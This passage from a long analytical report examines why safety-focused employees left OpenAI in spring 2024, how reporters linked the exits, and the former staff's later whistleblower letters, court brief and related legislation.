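In a separate post, Krueger wrote that technology companies can sow division "among those raising concerns or challenging their power" and so weaken people who try to hold them accountable. She said she cared deeply about preventing this.

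Krueger wrote that her concerns should not be "misread as narrow, speculative, or disconnected". Her wording closely fits a long-running argument between two groups of AI critics, though she didn't name them. Some critics fear that much more capable systems could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and they sometimes treat problems like bias as narrow by comparison. Others work on harms that already happen, such as discrimination, surveillance and the loss of jobs, and sometimes call the fear of catastrophe speculative.

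Suppose 60 researchers object to the release of a new model. Half think it discriminates against some users, and the other half think it could help criminals attack computer networks. All 60 want an independent review before release. If the company persuades each half that the other's worries are silly, it no longer faces a joint demand from 60 people. It might satisfy the 30 who worry about discrimination with a small fairness project, then release the model without any review.

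Krueger was writing about technology companies in general and didn't accuse OpenAI of doing this. The two groups would also be divided without any company's involvement, because they disagree about which problems are most urgent and compete for money and attention. Her warning is most useful where both groups want the same thing, such as an outside review, but it doesn't help them decide how to divide a limited budget.

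She followed her own advice in at least one respect. The Decoder noted that the same week, she praised Kokotajlo, whose worries were mostly about AGI.

### What she has done since

In April 2025 Krueger joined 11 other former employees in a court brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Later that month she and Ryan Lowe signed an open letter against the restructuring, Fortune reported.

She is now an independent researcher affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. According to her profile there, she "has long challenged the assumption that A(G)I is inevitable". She supports people resisting the race to develop more powerful AI and spread it through every part of society.

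Krueger also volunteers for Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to end the race to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its founder is her brother David Krueger, an AI professor who started a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. Evitable's main message is that AI is "a political choice" and not inevitable.

This demand goes much further than anything in her resignation posts. In 2024 she asked for better processes, which a company could introduce while still building AGI. She now wants to help stop the race altogether. Her profile suggests she had doubts about AGI for a long time, possibly while still at OpenAI, but her posts at the time didn't give opposition to building it as a reason for leaving.

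### Cullen O'Keefe

After leaving OpenAI's governance staff in April 2024, O'Keefe became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank that studies the legal problems raised by advanced AI. Gizmodo reported that he frequently blogs about AI safety and wrote that he would continue to pursue "safe and beneficial AGI, but now in an independent role".

"Independent" could mean that O'Keefe had felt constrained at OpenAI. It is also an ordinary way to describe a job outside a company, and he had an obvious professional reason to want one. Readers will wonder whether an AI law proposed by an OpenAI employee suits OpenAI, and they have less reason to wonder if a think tank proposes it.

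O'Keefe also said publicly that he was "not under any non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI". This makes his lack of complaint somewhat better evidence of a friendly departure than Saunders's "no comment" was, but it isn't conclusive, because a legal researcher may not want to start a new job by attacking his old employer. Nothing O'Keefe said shows that he had lost confidence in OpenAI.

### Ryan Lowe

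Lowe joined OpenAI in November 2019 and became a research manager specialising in alignment, according to The Org's *Ryan Lowe*. He had about four years' experience of alignment work there when he left. Before joining OpenAI, he was a graduate student at McGill University, where his work included dialogue systems.

He gave no reason for leaving. His praise for Leike and his mention of new projects could fit a disagreement with OpenAI's leadership, a wish to do something else, or both. He also doesn't appear to have said whether he signed the exit agreement, so his silence is harder to interpret than O'Keefe's.

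In 2025 he signed an open letter opposing OpenAI's plans to restructure. The letter can't establish why he left, because he signed it at least 11 months after leaving, in response to those plans, and he may have formed his opinion in between.

Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* later counted Lowe and O'Keefe among the safety-focused employees who had left. That is a fair description of their work if safety includes legal and policy research, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that they resigned over safety.

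### Diane Yoon, Chris Clark and Sherry Lachman

Three managers outside safety research left during the same period. Yoon, the vice president of people, and Clark, the head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, left at the start of May, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI resignations are reaching an alarming level*. Lachman, the head of social impact, also left that spring. None of them seems to have given a public reason.

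After the board crisis, about six months before he left, Clark wrote that he had "never been more proud to work here". He could have changed his mind by May, but there is no evidence that he did. His job might still suggest a connection between his exit and the others. He ran the operations of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and managed projects with what the company called "mission-aligned partners", so he was well placed to notice if it was abandoning its mission.

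Yoon, one of OpenAI's longest-serving managers, had signed one of its separation letters and left about two weeks before Vox revealed the exit agreement. Linking her departure to the agreement would also be speculation, since people leave demanding jobs after many years for many reasons. Fast Company Middle East suggested burnout and better offers as possible explanations for the wider run of departures.

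Linking any of the three to safety would require more direct evidence, such as a statement from the person, an internal message or a colleague's account of a dispute. Lachman's case has the least evidence. The "social impact" in Lachman's job title sounds close to Krueger's concerns about inequality and rights, but it doesn't show why Lachman resigned.

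## How reporters connected the exits

The first departures from OpenAI became public separately in April 2024. A few bloggers and forum readers soon linked them, but the press mostly did so after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned on 14 May. Three days later, Vox counted seven departures and attributed them to safety-minded staff losing faith in Sam Altman.

### Separate items in April

The Information's report on the dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov came out first and relied on one person with knowledge of the situation. It called Aschenbrenner an "ally of Sutskever" in its headline and mentioned that Altman had recently returned to the board, so readers had reason from the start to connect the dismissals with the board crisis.

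The story changed a little as other outlets repeated it. The Information had called Izmailov a reasoning researcher who had also spent time on the safety team. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* called both men safety researchers and said the firings came "after an internal power struggle". Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* stayed closer to the original and repeated that it was unclear what the two had leaked. A month later, Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov* added that the leaks had gone to journalists. All three credited The Information, so all four accounts relied on the same anonymous person.

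Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation became public a week after the dismissals, when forum users noticed a new line in his LessWrong profile. Business Insider also reported it, according to Gizmodo. The profile line was better evidence than the dismissals because Kokotajlo wrote it himself and gave his reason.

Zvi mentioned all three exits in a single sentence of his weekly newsletter that same month. In early May, a reader replying to William_S linked William Saunders's resignation to Kokotajlo's and to one of the dismissals, and concluded that OpenAI "appears to be losing its most safety-conscious people". The press wrote much the same two weeks later. But of the three people the reader linked, only Kokotajlo had said that he left over how OpenAI was behaving.

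### The week of 14 May

Hetzner published his article in Fortune the morning after Sutskever and Leike resigned. He opened by asking whether OpenAI's safety team was "gradually being hollowed out", and he linked the two resignations to the departures of Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Saunders.

Hetzner had no new information about the three earlier departures, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. He relied on public posts. Carroll Wainwright, a researcher still at the company, wrote that nobody had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman called the departures "an exodus of safety researchers". The article usefully gathered five names for a business audience, but Kokotajlo had never been on the team that Hetzner thought might be emptying.

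Hetzner also pointed out that Sutskever didn't fit the pattern, because he seemed to be leaving for a personal project and not because of safety concerns. He repeated a question that had been circulating online since November, "What did Ilya see?", and cited an earlier Reuters report that Altman's removal might have been connected with a secret project on AI capable of higher reasoning. The theory was that a frightening discovery had driven people out, but none of those who left had said anything like that.

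The same week, the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer, posted a list of seven safety researchers who had left, adding Izmailov and Cullen O'Keefe to Hetzner's five. Commenters under the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* together named the same seven. The list required no inside knowledge because all seven names were already public.

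### Samuel's article in Vox

Vox's *I lost trust* (2024), by the reporter Sigal Samuel, gave the departures a common explanation when it was published on 17 May. Samuel wrote that OpenAI had been losing safety-conscious employees for months, and that besides Sutskever and Leike, "at least five more" had quit or been "pushed out" since the board tried to fire Altman in November 2023. The names The Decoder listed in its summary of her article match Hashim's. Both counts could have come from the same public posts, so they don't confirm each other.

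Samuel had good reason to mention the November crisis, but starting the count there makes the crisis look like the cause before the reader has seen any evidence that it was. A count starting in February would have produced the same total, because Saunders, the first of the seven to leave, left three months after the crisis.

Samuel thought the departures had less to do with pessimism about technology than with pessimism about people, particularly Altman. She rejected the idea that Sutskever had seen something terrifying. According to "sources familiar with the company", safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman. One anonymous insider described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one".

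The insider's metaphor described trust falling away, but a reader who has just seen a list of departures may take it to mean that each resignation caused the next. Samuel's article didn't establish that. Gretchen Krueger, who left soon afterwards, said she had made her decision independently.

#### Who said what

Of the seven, Samuel quoted only Kokotajlo from an interview. He said he had lost trust gradually, which supports her claim that the change was slow, but he was talking about the leadership as a whole, not Altman in particular. His remark that "many of us" felt the same was one person's report of his colleagues' views, though he was well placed to know.

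Anonymous insiders made the more personal claims. According to The Decoder's summary, they accused Altman of being manipulative and of acting in ways that contradicted his public statements about safety. A source with inside knowledge also told Samuel that employees had gradually stopped believing OpenAI meant what it said about its values. This may have been the same person who compared the loss of trust to dominoes. Samuel wrote of "sources", so she had at least two, but Kokotajlo could have been one of them.

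Anonymity was reasonable because people who criticised OpenAI could lose a lot of money. But it leaves readers unable to tell whether an insider worked with Altman every week or heard about him from friends. An account from a source who saw Altman make and then break a promise to the safety team would be much stronger evidence than one from a source who noticed a bad mood.

Leike's posts of the same day partly supported Samuel's account. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time", which also suggests a gradual process. But he didn't mention Altman, and people can disagree with a chief executive for years about priorities, such as how to divide computing power, without distrusting him.

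The other five had said nothing by then that supported Samuel's explanation. Sutskever had named Altman among the leaders he trusted to build safe AGI, and the other four had made no public complaint. Only one of the seven had said publicly that he no longer trusted the company's leaders. Samuel attributed the shortage of named critics to the exit agreement, which her colleague Kelsey Piper revealed the same day, but their silence still isn't evidence that they distrusted Altman.

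Her account seems better supported now than it was by the evidence she had in May. Saunders later wrote that the board crisis had reduced his trust in OpenAI's leadership, and Aschenbrenner described a long dispute with the leadership over security.

The Decoder offered other explanations. Pressure from competitors might have led OpenAI to put speed before safety, or its managers might have decided that AGI was further away than they had thought. These are possible, but they don't rule out Samuel's explanation. If OpenAI had promised to put safety first and then given way to competitors, its safety researchers could have lost trust in Altman for that reason.

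### How the lists differed

The published lists overlapped more than their totals suggest. Zvi also counted seven, but he left out O'Keefe and included Ryan Lowe. Gary Marcus named only four in the post that Hetzner reproduced.

| Name | Marcus | Hetzner | Hashim | Samuel | Zvi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jan Leike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
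| Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| William Saunders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pavel Izmailov | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cullen O'Keefe | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ryan Lowe | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gretchen Krueger | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The total depends on which departures are counted. The table includes nine people, among them Krueger, who announced her exit too late for any of the lists. Three of the nine, Kokotajlo, Leike and Krueger, resigned and publicly criticised OpenAI as they left. Headlines about nine safety departures and three protest resignations could both be accurate, but they would give readers very different ideas of what had happened.

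On 23 May, Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that "many dozens" of employees still worked on AI safety. If that meant 60, seven departures in half a year would be about a tenth of the safety staff. The superalignment team lost a much larger share of its members.

### Who had signed the staff letter

Gizmodo also looked for evidence in the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. If the people who left in spring 2024 had refused to sign it, that would suggest they already had doubts about him. Unlike an interview, it would show what they did before anyone was writing about an exodus.

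Five of the seven people Samuel named, all except Sutskever and Izmailov, were missing from the early copy that Gizmodo checked. So was Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had also left but was not known mainly for safety work. Quartz published almost the same text word for word, so its article is not an independent check.

Of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, 68 were missing from that copy. If the seven had been typical of the staff, fewer than one of them would have been missing on average, so chance is a poor explanation for five absences.

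The copy doesn't prove that any of the five refused to sign, because roughly 36 of the 68 people missing from it added their names later. With no other information, someone missing from the copy was slightly more likely than not to have signed eventually. Gizmodo acknowledged that the missing people either hadn't signed or had been among the last to do so. In June, Aschenbrenner said he had refused.

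Refusing to sign the letter also didn't mean supporting Altman's removal. Leike had publicly called for the board to resign, and Aschenbrenner thought it probably should. Both men could have wanted the directors gone without wanting to threaten a move to Microsoft.

Another problem is that Gizmodo looked up only people who had left. To find out whether missing signatures were connected with leaving, it would also have needed to check safety staff who stayed. Wainwright, whose tribute to Leike was quoted by Hetzner, was still at OpenAI in mid-May but was also missing from the same copy.

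A forum user later made a fuller comparison, using all the departures the user could verify by late September 2024:

| When the employee signed | Number of employees | Known to have left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first leaked copy | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Between the first and last leaked copies | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
| Later or never | 68 | 19 | 27.9% |

People missing from the last copy of the letter were nearly six times as likely to have left as those who signed first. Of the 19 who had left, 11 had worked on superalignment or closely with the team. This is better evidence than Gizmodo's of a link between early doubts and later exits. But the shared document that staff used to sign had crashed, so some names probably appeared late for technical reasons. Some of the missing people may also have been away that weekend.

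Sutskever, Izmailov, Lowe and Krueger had all signed before the first leak, but they also left. Krueger later criticised OpenAI's accountability and transparency, so her support for Altman's return evidently hadn't resolved her other concerns.

The Decoder drew the opposite lesson from the letter, arguing that such broad support for Altman suggested there was no widespread problem with his leadership. That may be true of the company as a whole, but about 32 people never signed, and the superalignment team had only about 20 members. The entire team could have refused, and about 96 percent of the staff could still have signed.

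### What outlets repeated and what they added

The Decoder and several forum posts soon reproduced Kokotajlo's statement to Vox, and a law professor used it in an essay the following week. His estimate of the equity he had given up reached the press from a LessWrong thread started by simeon c. Some readers thought the thread had also prompted Piper's investigation of the exit agreement and asked her to confirm it, but she doesn't seem to have replied there.

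Other reporters added new evidence. According to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, TechCrunch quoted someone from the superalignment team who said that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for computing power. This supported Leike's complaint, although the person could also have been one of Samuel's sources. Piper had documents, which were the strongest evidence anyone published that month. They proved that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to keep quiet but didn't show why they had left.

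| Claim | Kind of evidence in May 2024 | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaks | Anonymous source | One person who spoke to The Information |
| Kokotajlo left because he had lost trust in the leadership | Named statement | Kokotajlo |
| Safety staff had lost faith in Altman personally | Anonymous sources | An unknown number of insiders who spoke to Samuel |
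| The superalignment team was short of computing power | Named statement and anonymous source | Leike, and a team member who spoke to TechCrunch |
| OpenAI threatened leavers' equity | Documents | Papers that Piper obtained |
| Five of Samuel's seven were missing from the staff letter | Incomplete document | Gizmodo's check of one copy |

Kokotajlo knows best why he resigned, so a second source could add little to his account. The claim about Altman needs more support because it describes what a whole group of people thought, and in May its sources were one named person and an unknown number of anonymous ones.

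The dismissals also needed a second source, because The Information had relied on only one. Aschenbrenner became the second source for his own dismissal when he gave his account in June. Izmailov doesn't seem to have given a comparable account, so his inclusion in the lists of departures still depends on The Information's source.

### From a list of exits to an argument

The essay that used Kokotajlo's statement, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), appeared on 22 May. Salib argued that OpenAI was probably the best place in the world for someone who wanted to make advanced AI safe, because it had the best models to study, talented colleagues and enormous resources, and its employees would be the first to see a dangerous system. Salib concluded that Leike, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe would have given all of this up only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety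 work.

He found it implausible that the superalignment team had become unnecessary, because Sutskever and Leike were talented enough to get equally prestigious jobs at OpenAI making its models more capable. He also thought it would be irresponsible for OpenAI to disband the team ten months after calling its own technology an existential threat, whatever it had learned since.

Salib's argument fits Leike and Kokotajlo well, since both said they had lost confidence in the company's direction, but it fits poorly for O'Keefe, a governance researcher who left for a think tank. Access to the best models matters much less to someone who studies AI law, and independence from an AI company may matter more. Even a technical researcher can decide that another employer would make better use of their work without thinking that OpenAI has given up on safety.

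Goldman, writing in Fortune the next day, was more careful about the cause. She said that Altman's direct involvement in the departures was "not clear", though she found it hard to imagine that the tone he set had nothing to do with them. She also suggested that a clash of cultures could have caused serious conflict over priorities even if everyone trusted Altman. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI had hired hundreds of people, often from product, sales and marketing, while many earlier employees had come from AI research or safety. Daniel Newman, an industry analyst and her main outside source, thought some of the trouble was common in fast-growing start-ups.

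Goldman added Krueger to the story but overstated one of Krueger's posts to make it fit. She wrote that Krueger had suggested OpenAI was sowing division among its own teams, but in the passage she quoted, Krueger was describing what "tech companies in general" can do to people who challenge their power.

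## What former employees did together afterwards

The people who left OpenAI in spring 2024 didn't leave as a group. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that it was not "a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up". After leaving, some of them acted together by signing an open letter in June 2024, a letter about a California bill in August and a court brief in April 2025. William Saunders and Kokotajlo signed all three, and Gretchen Krueger signed the brief. None of the other six people who left signed any of them.

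### The right-to-warn letter

Thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current and two former employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

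The four current employees shared the concerns of people who had left. But outsiders can't tell what jobs these four did or what they had seen, and they were a tiny part of the company.

The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. It said this leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. The risks it listed ranged from worsening inequality and misinformation to human extinction. They included both the present harms that worried Krueger, who wasn't among the named signatories, and the future ones that worried Kokotajlo.

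Ordinary whistleblower law was little help to the former employees because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. An engineer might think her company rushed its tests of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but if no law specifies how thorough those tests must be, she has no violation to report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" only when government employees make them. Private-sector staff are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of legal violations.

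The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles.

- **No bans on criticism.** Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish it by interfering with equity people had already earned. OpenAI had conceded much of this on 23 May, when it released most former staff from their exit agreements. The letter's wording would also cover the mutual agreements that OpenAI had left in force.
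- **An anonymous channel.** Employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The process had to be "verifiably anonymous", so that people wouldn't simply have to trust the company not to identify them.
- **Open criticism.** Current and former employees could speak to the public about risks as long as they protected trade secrets. An engineer could say that testing had been too short, for example, without explaining how the model worked.
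- **Disclosure as a last resort.** Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees would have to try it first. Until then, they would be free to go to the public.

A company would find the last of these hardest to accept, because an employee could misjudge a risk or publish details that made a dangerous capability easier to copy. The letter said people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but it didn't say who would decide whether a reporting channel was adequate or had failed.

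OpenAI answered that it welcomed rigorous debate. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that OpenAI had also created an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns. That met part of the request for an anonymous channel, but a company hotline does not replace access to a regulator or an independent organisation.

Newton sympathised with people who warn of problems that haven't happened yet, but he found the allegations thin and complained that such letters have "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like in practice. In the letter, the signatories had attributed the lack of detail to broad confidentiality agreements, which they wrote "block us from voicing our concerns". Outsiders could hardly check that explanation in June. Saunders gave it some support in September, when he told the Senate about security weaknesses he had known of at OpenAI, so he at least had more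 to say than he had made public by June.

The demand for a right to speak also doesn't depend on whether any of the thirteen signatories had something important to disclose, since a later employee might.

### The letter on California's SB 1047

In August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo used their resignations to argue for SB 1047, a California bill. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety plan, and it would have protected employees who warned the state's attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, and the two men replied the next day in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature.

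In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had joined the company to help make powerful AI safe and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems". Kokotajlo's statements in April had been about responsibility and hadn't mentioned honesty. By the time of the August letter, he had also seen how Sam Altman responded when the exit agreement became public, so the joint wording may partly reflect what he learned after he left.

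OpenAI's objection was mainly about who should regulate. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in the letter from OpenAI (2024) that the company supported the bill's focus on safe development. But he argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were national security matters, that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and suggested that states concentrate on narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. He did not mention the bill's protection for whistleblowers.

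Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that the federal proposals OpenAI preferred didn't protect whistleblowers and wouldn't stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They wrote that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful rules, and could override California's law if it ever did. They called the fear of an exodus contrived, since OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and hadn't followed through. They also said OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required.

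That last argument is their best one, because a company that intends to keep a promise loses little when the law requires it to. But it doesn't prove their suspicion that OpenAI was acting in bad faith. A voluntary promise carries no penalties and lets the company decide what it means, and a company can have ordinary reasons to prefer one national rule to fifty state rules. Kwon could also name federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed, including one to give the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

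In the letter, the two men asked for less than they had in June, when they wanted employees to be able to warn the public. They praised SB 1047 for protecting only disclosures to government officials, a limit they said respected companies' intellectual property. They probably accepted the narrower protection because it had a chance of becoming law. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

#### The evidence behind the letter

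Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI had "not given the public reason for confidence". They cited the exit agreement, the early use of GPT-4 in India, the Bing chatbot's threats to users, a security breach, the dismissal of a colleague who had raised security concerns, and the departures of prominent safety researchers.

Most of these claims came with a link to a news report or a public statement, and some of those sources relied on the former employees themselves. The letter presented the claim about the test in India as fact, but linked to a *New York Times* article in which Kokotajlo had reported only what some employees believed. Saunders's signature doesn't show that he had separate knowledge of the test. For the claim about Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal, the letter relied on his own account of why OpenAI fired him.

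Later reporting made the India claim much stronger, so including it in the letter turned out to be justified. But in August 2024, the newspaper, Kokotajlo and Saunders together counted as only one source for the claim.

### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked for permission to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. An amicus brief lets people who aren't parties to a case offer the judge information or arguments. OpenAI planned to restructure, and Musk, who had helped found it, was suing to keep it from becoming a for-profit company. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the former employees.

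*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists all twelve. Only Kokotajlo, Krueger and Saunders had left during the spring 2024 exits. The other nine were Hilton and Wainwright, who had signed the right-to-warn letter, and Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Jeffrey Wu. The twelve worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, according to NBC San Diego.

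Their main concern was that OpenAI's nonprofit would lose control of the business. The nonprofit existed to serve the mission, and its board could in principle overrule the business when profit and safety conflicted. The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports that the company's leaders wanted to give investors control. The former employees argued that if the nonprofit gave up its controlling role, this would "fundamentally violate its mission", because it would no longer oversee the development of AI.

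According to The Decoder, they also argued that the structure had been essential for attracting people who cared about safety. Someone might have chosen OpenAI over another employer because a nonprofit was in charge. If the company later removed that control, it would still benefit from work the person had agreed to do partly for that reason. This is a good moral argument, but the legal right it gave former staff is less clear, since a recruit who relies on a company's stated mission doesn't necessarily have a contract to preserve it.

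Markov made much harsher claims in a three-page declaration of his own. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreement. He also said OpenAI had used its charter as "a smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff. Markov was speaking only for himself, not for the other eleven. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

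OpenAI didn't comment directly on the filing's allegations about Altman. It said the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that only its existing for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. It added that Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, had the same structure. This response didn't fully answer the former employees, because a nonprofit can survive and keep its mission without controlling the company that builds the technology.

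Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and didn't help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. She didn't find the assertions false. She had earlier accepted a brief on the same subject from the advocacy group Encode, when she was deciding whether to halt the restructuring.

Fortune reports that the open letter Krueger and Ryan Lowe signed came less than two weeks after the brief and also went to the nonprofit's board. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the former employees were at most one of several sources of pressure.

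### What the jury heard in 2026

Campbell, one of the twelve, testified in person for Musk's side on the eighth day of the trial, in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that during her years at OpenAI the company had shifted its focus from research towards commercial products. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

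Campbell had worked on AGI readiness, which meant studying the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team. The company offered its members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the jury that the mission would be hard to achieve "without that kind of work being done".

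Piedmont Exedra also reports that she learned at that time that OpenAI would disband the superalignment team, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record, since that team had ended in May. Her testimony about her own team is more useful because it gives a first-hand reason for one later exit, but it doesn't explain why Saunders, Kokotajlo or Krueger had left months earlier.

The jury also watched part of a video deposition by Tasha McCauley, a director until November 2023. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and described resistance to oversight and repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour. She had stepped down before the spring departures, so she couldn't say why people left.

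Musk's lawyer asked another witness, the nonprofit governance expert David Schizer, about a contention that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct. He was assuming that the contention was true, as expert witnesses often do, so his answer didn't confirm it, though such testimony is easily mistaken for confirmation.

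The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict was about Musk's legal claims and didn't decide whether the former employees were right about the company's approach to safety.

### Agreement and corroboration

The three documents carry 27 signatures, but some people signed more than one. Fifteen people signed at least one by name. The June letter also had six anonymous signatories, and anywhere from none to all six may have signed the brief openly the following year, so the total is between 15 and 21 people.

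Those numbers are good evidence that distrust of OpenAI's leadership went beyond two or three unhappy people, but much weaker evidence for any particular claim. If twelve knowledgeable people read about a planned restructuring and all conclude that it betrays the mission, their agreement deserves some weight, but they are all judging the same announcement rather than supplying twelve separate facts.

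The sources on the exit agreement, by contrast, were independent of one another. Hilton and Kokotajlo each described papers that OpenAI had given them personally, and Piper had the company's own documents.

McCauley drew on her own dealings with Altman as a director, so her evidence is also separate from the employees' on the narrower question of whether he was open with the people meant to oversee him. It supports Markov's general distrust of Altman, but not his specific claim that Altman lied to staff about the exit agreement, which became public six months after she left the board.

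### What became of the request for legal protection

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It protects some employees of the largest AI developers who report serious dangers to the authorities or inside the company. Sayidali and colleagues note that a safety disclosure counts only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expected a model to help criminals shut down one hospital, injuring 20 people, might have no protection.

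The California law also covers fewer people than its early supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably cover someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but might not cover a governance researcher who forecasts AI progress, as Kokotajlo did, or a product engineer who notices a problem.

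The main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. His office links the bill to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, the practice that former OpenAI staff had made public a year earlier. Twenty-two groups have written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill.

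The bill would use the "substantial and specific" danger test that already applies to government employees. Staff could report what they reasonably believed to be a danger to public safety, public health or national security without identifying a broken law. The bill would also bar companies from requiring staff to agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of open court.

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill would cover former employees and contractors, and would protect warnings about weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board was about that kind of weakness. If the bill had been law in 2023 and the memo was one reason for his dismissal, as he says, he would have had a much stronger legal claim. The bill would have given him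 less protection for sending a document to three outside researchers, who were neither his employer nor the government.

SB 53 and Grassley's bill both protect people who go to officials or raise concerns within the company. The right-to-warn letter also asked that employees be free to take confidential information to the public when those routes fail, and neither measure gives them that freedom.

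The federal bill has stalled. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill containing almost the same protections. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the federal bill's best chance of reaching a vote. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. On 5 November The Legal 500 still described it as pending.

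A separate House effort could also affect California's law. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a June 2026 draft that included whistleblower protections but would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Its sponsors later split it into several bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to one sponsor's office, quoted in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). California employees could then depend on whatever protections Congress substituted for those in SB 53.

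Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

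## Whether the exits had a common cause

No single reason explains why all nine people left OpenAI in spring 2024. Four of them gave no complaint about the company, either when they left or in later accounts, and the other five had different but overlapping complaints. But safety staff left at a much higher rate that year than normal, so coincidence is a poor explanation for the exits as a group.

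### What each person complained about

The table counts the problems at OpenAI that each person named when explaining their departure, even if the explanation came months later. It leaves out the joint letters, because a signature doesn't show which points mattered most to the person signing.

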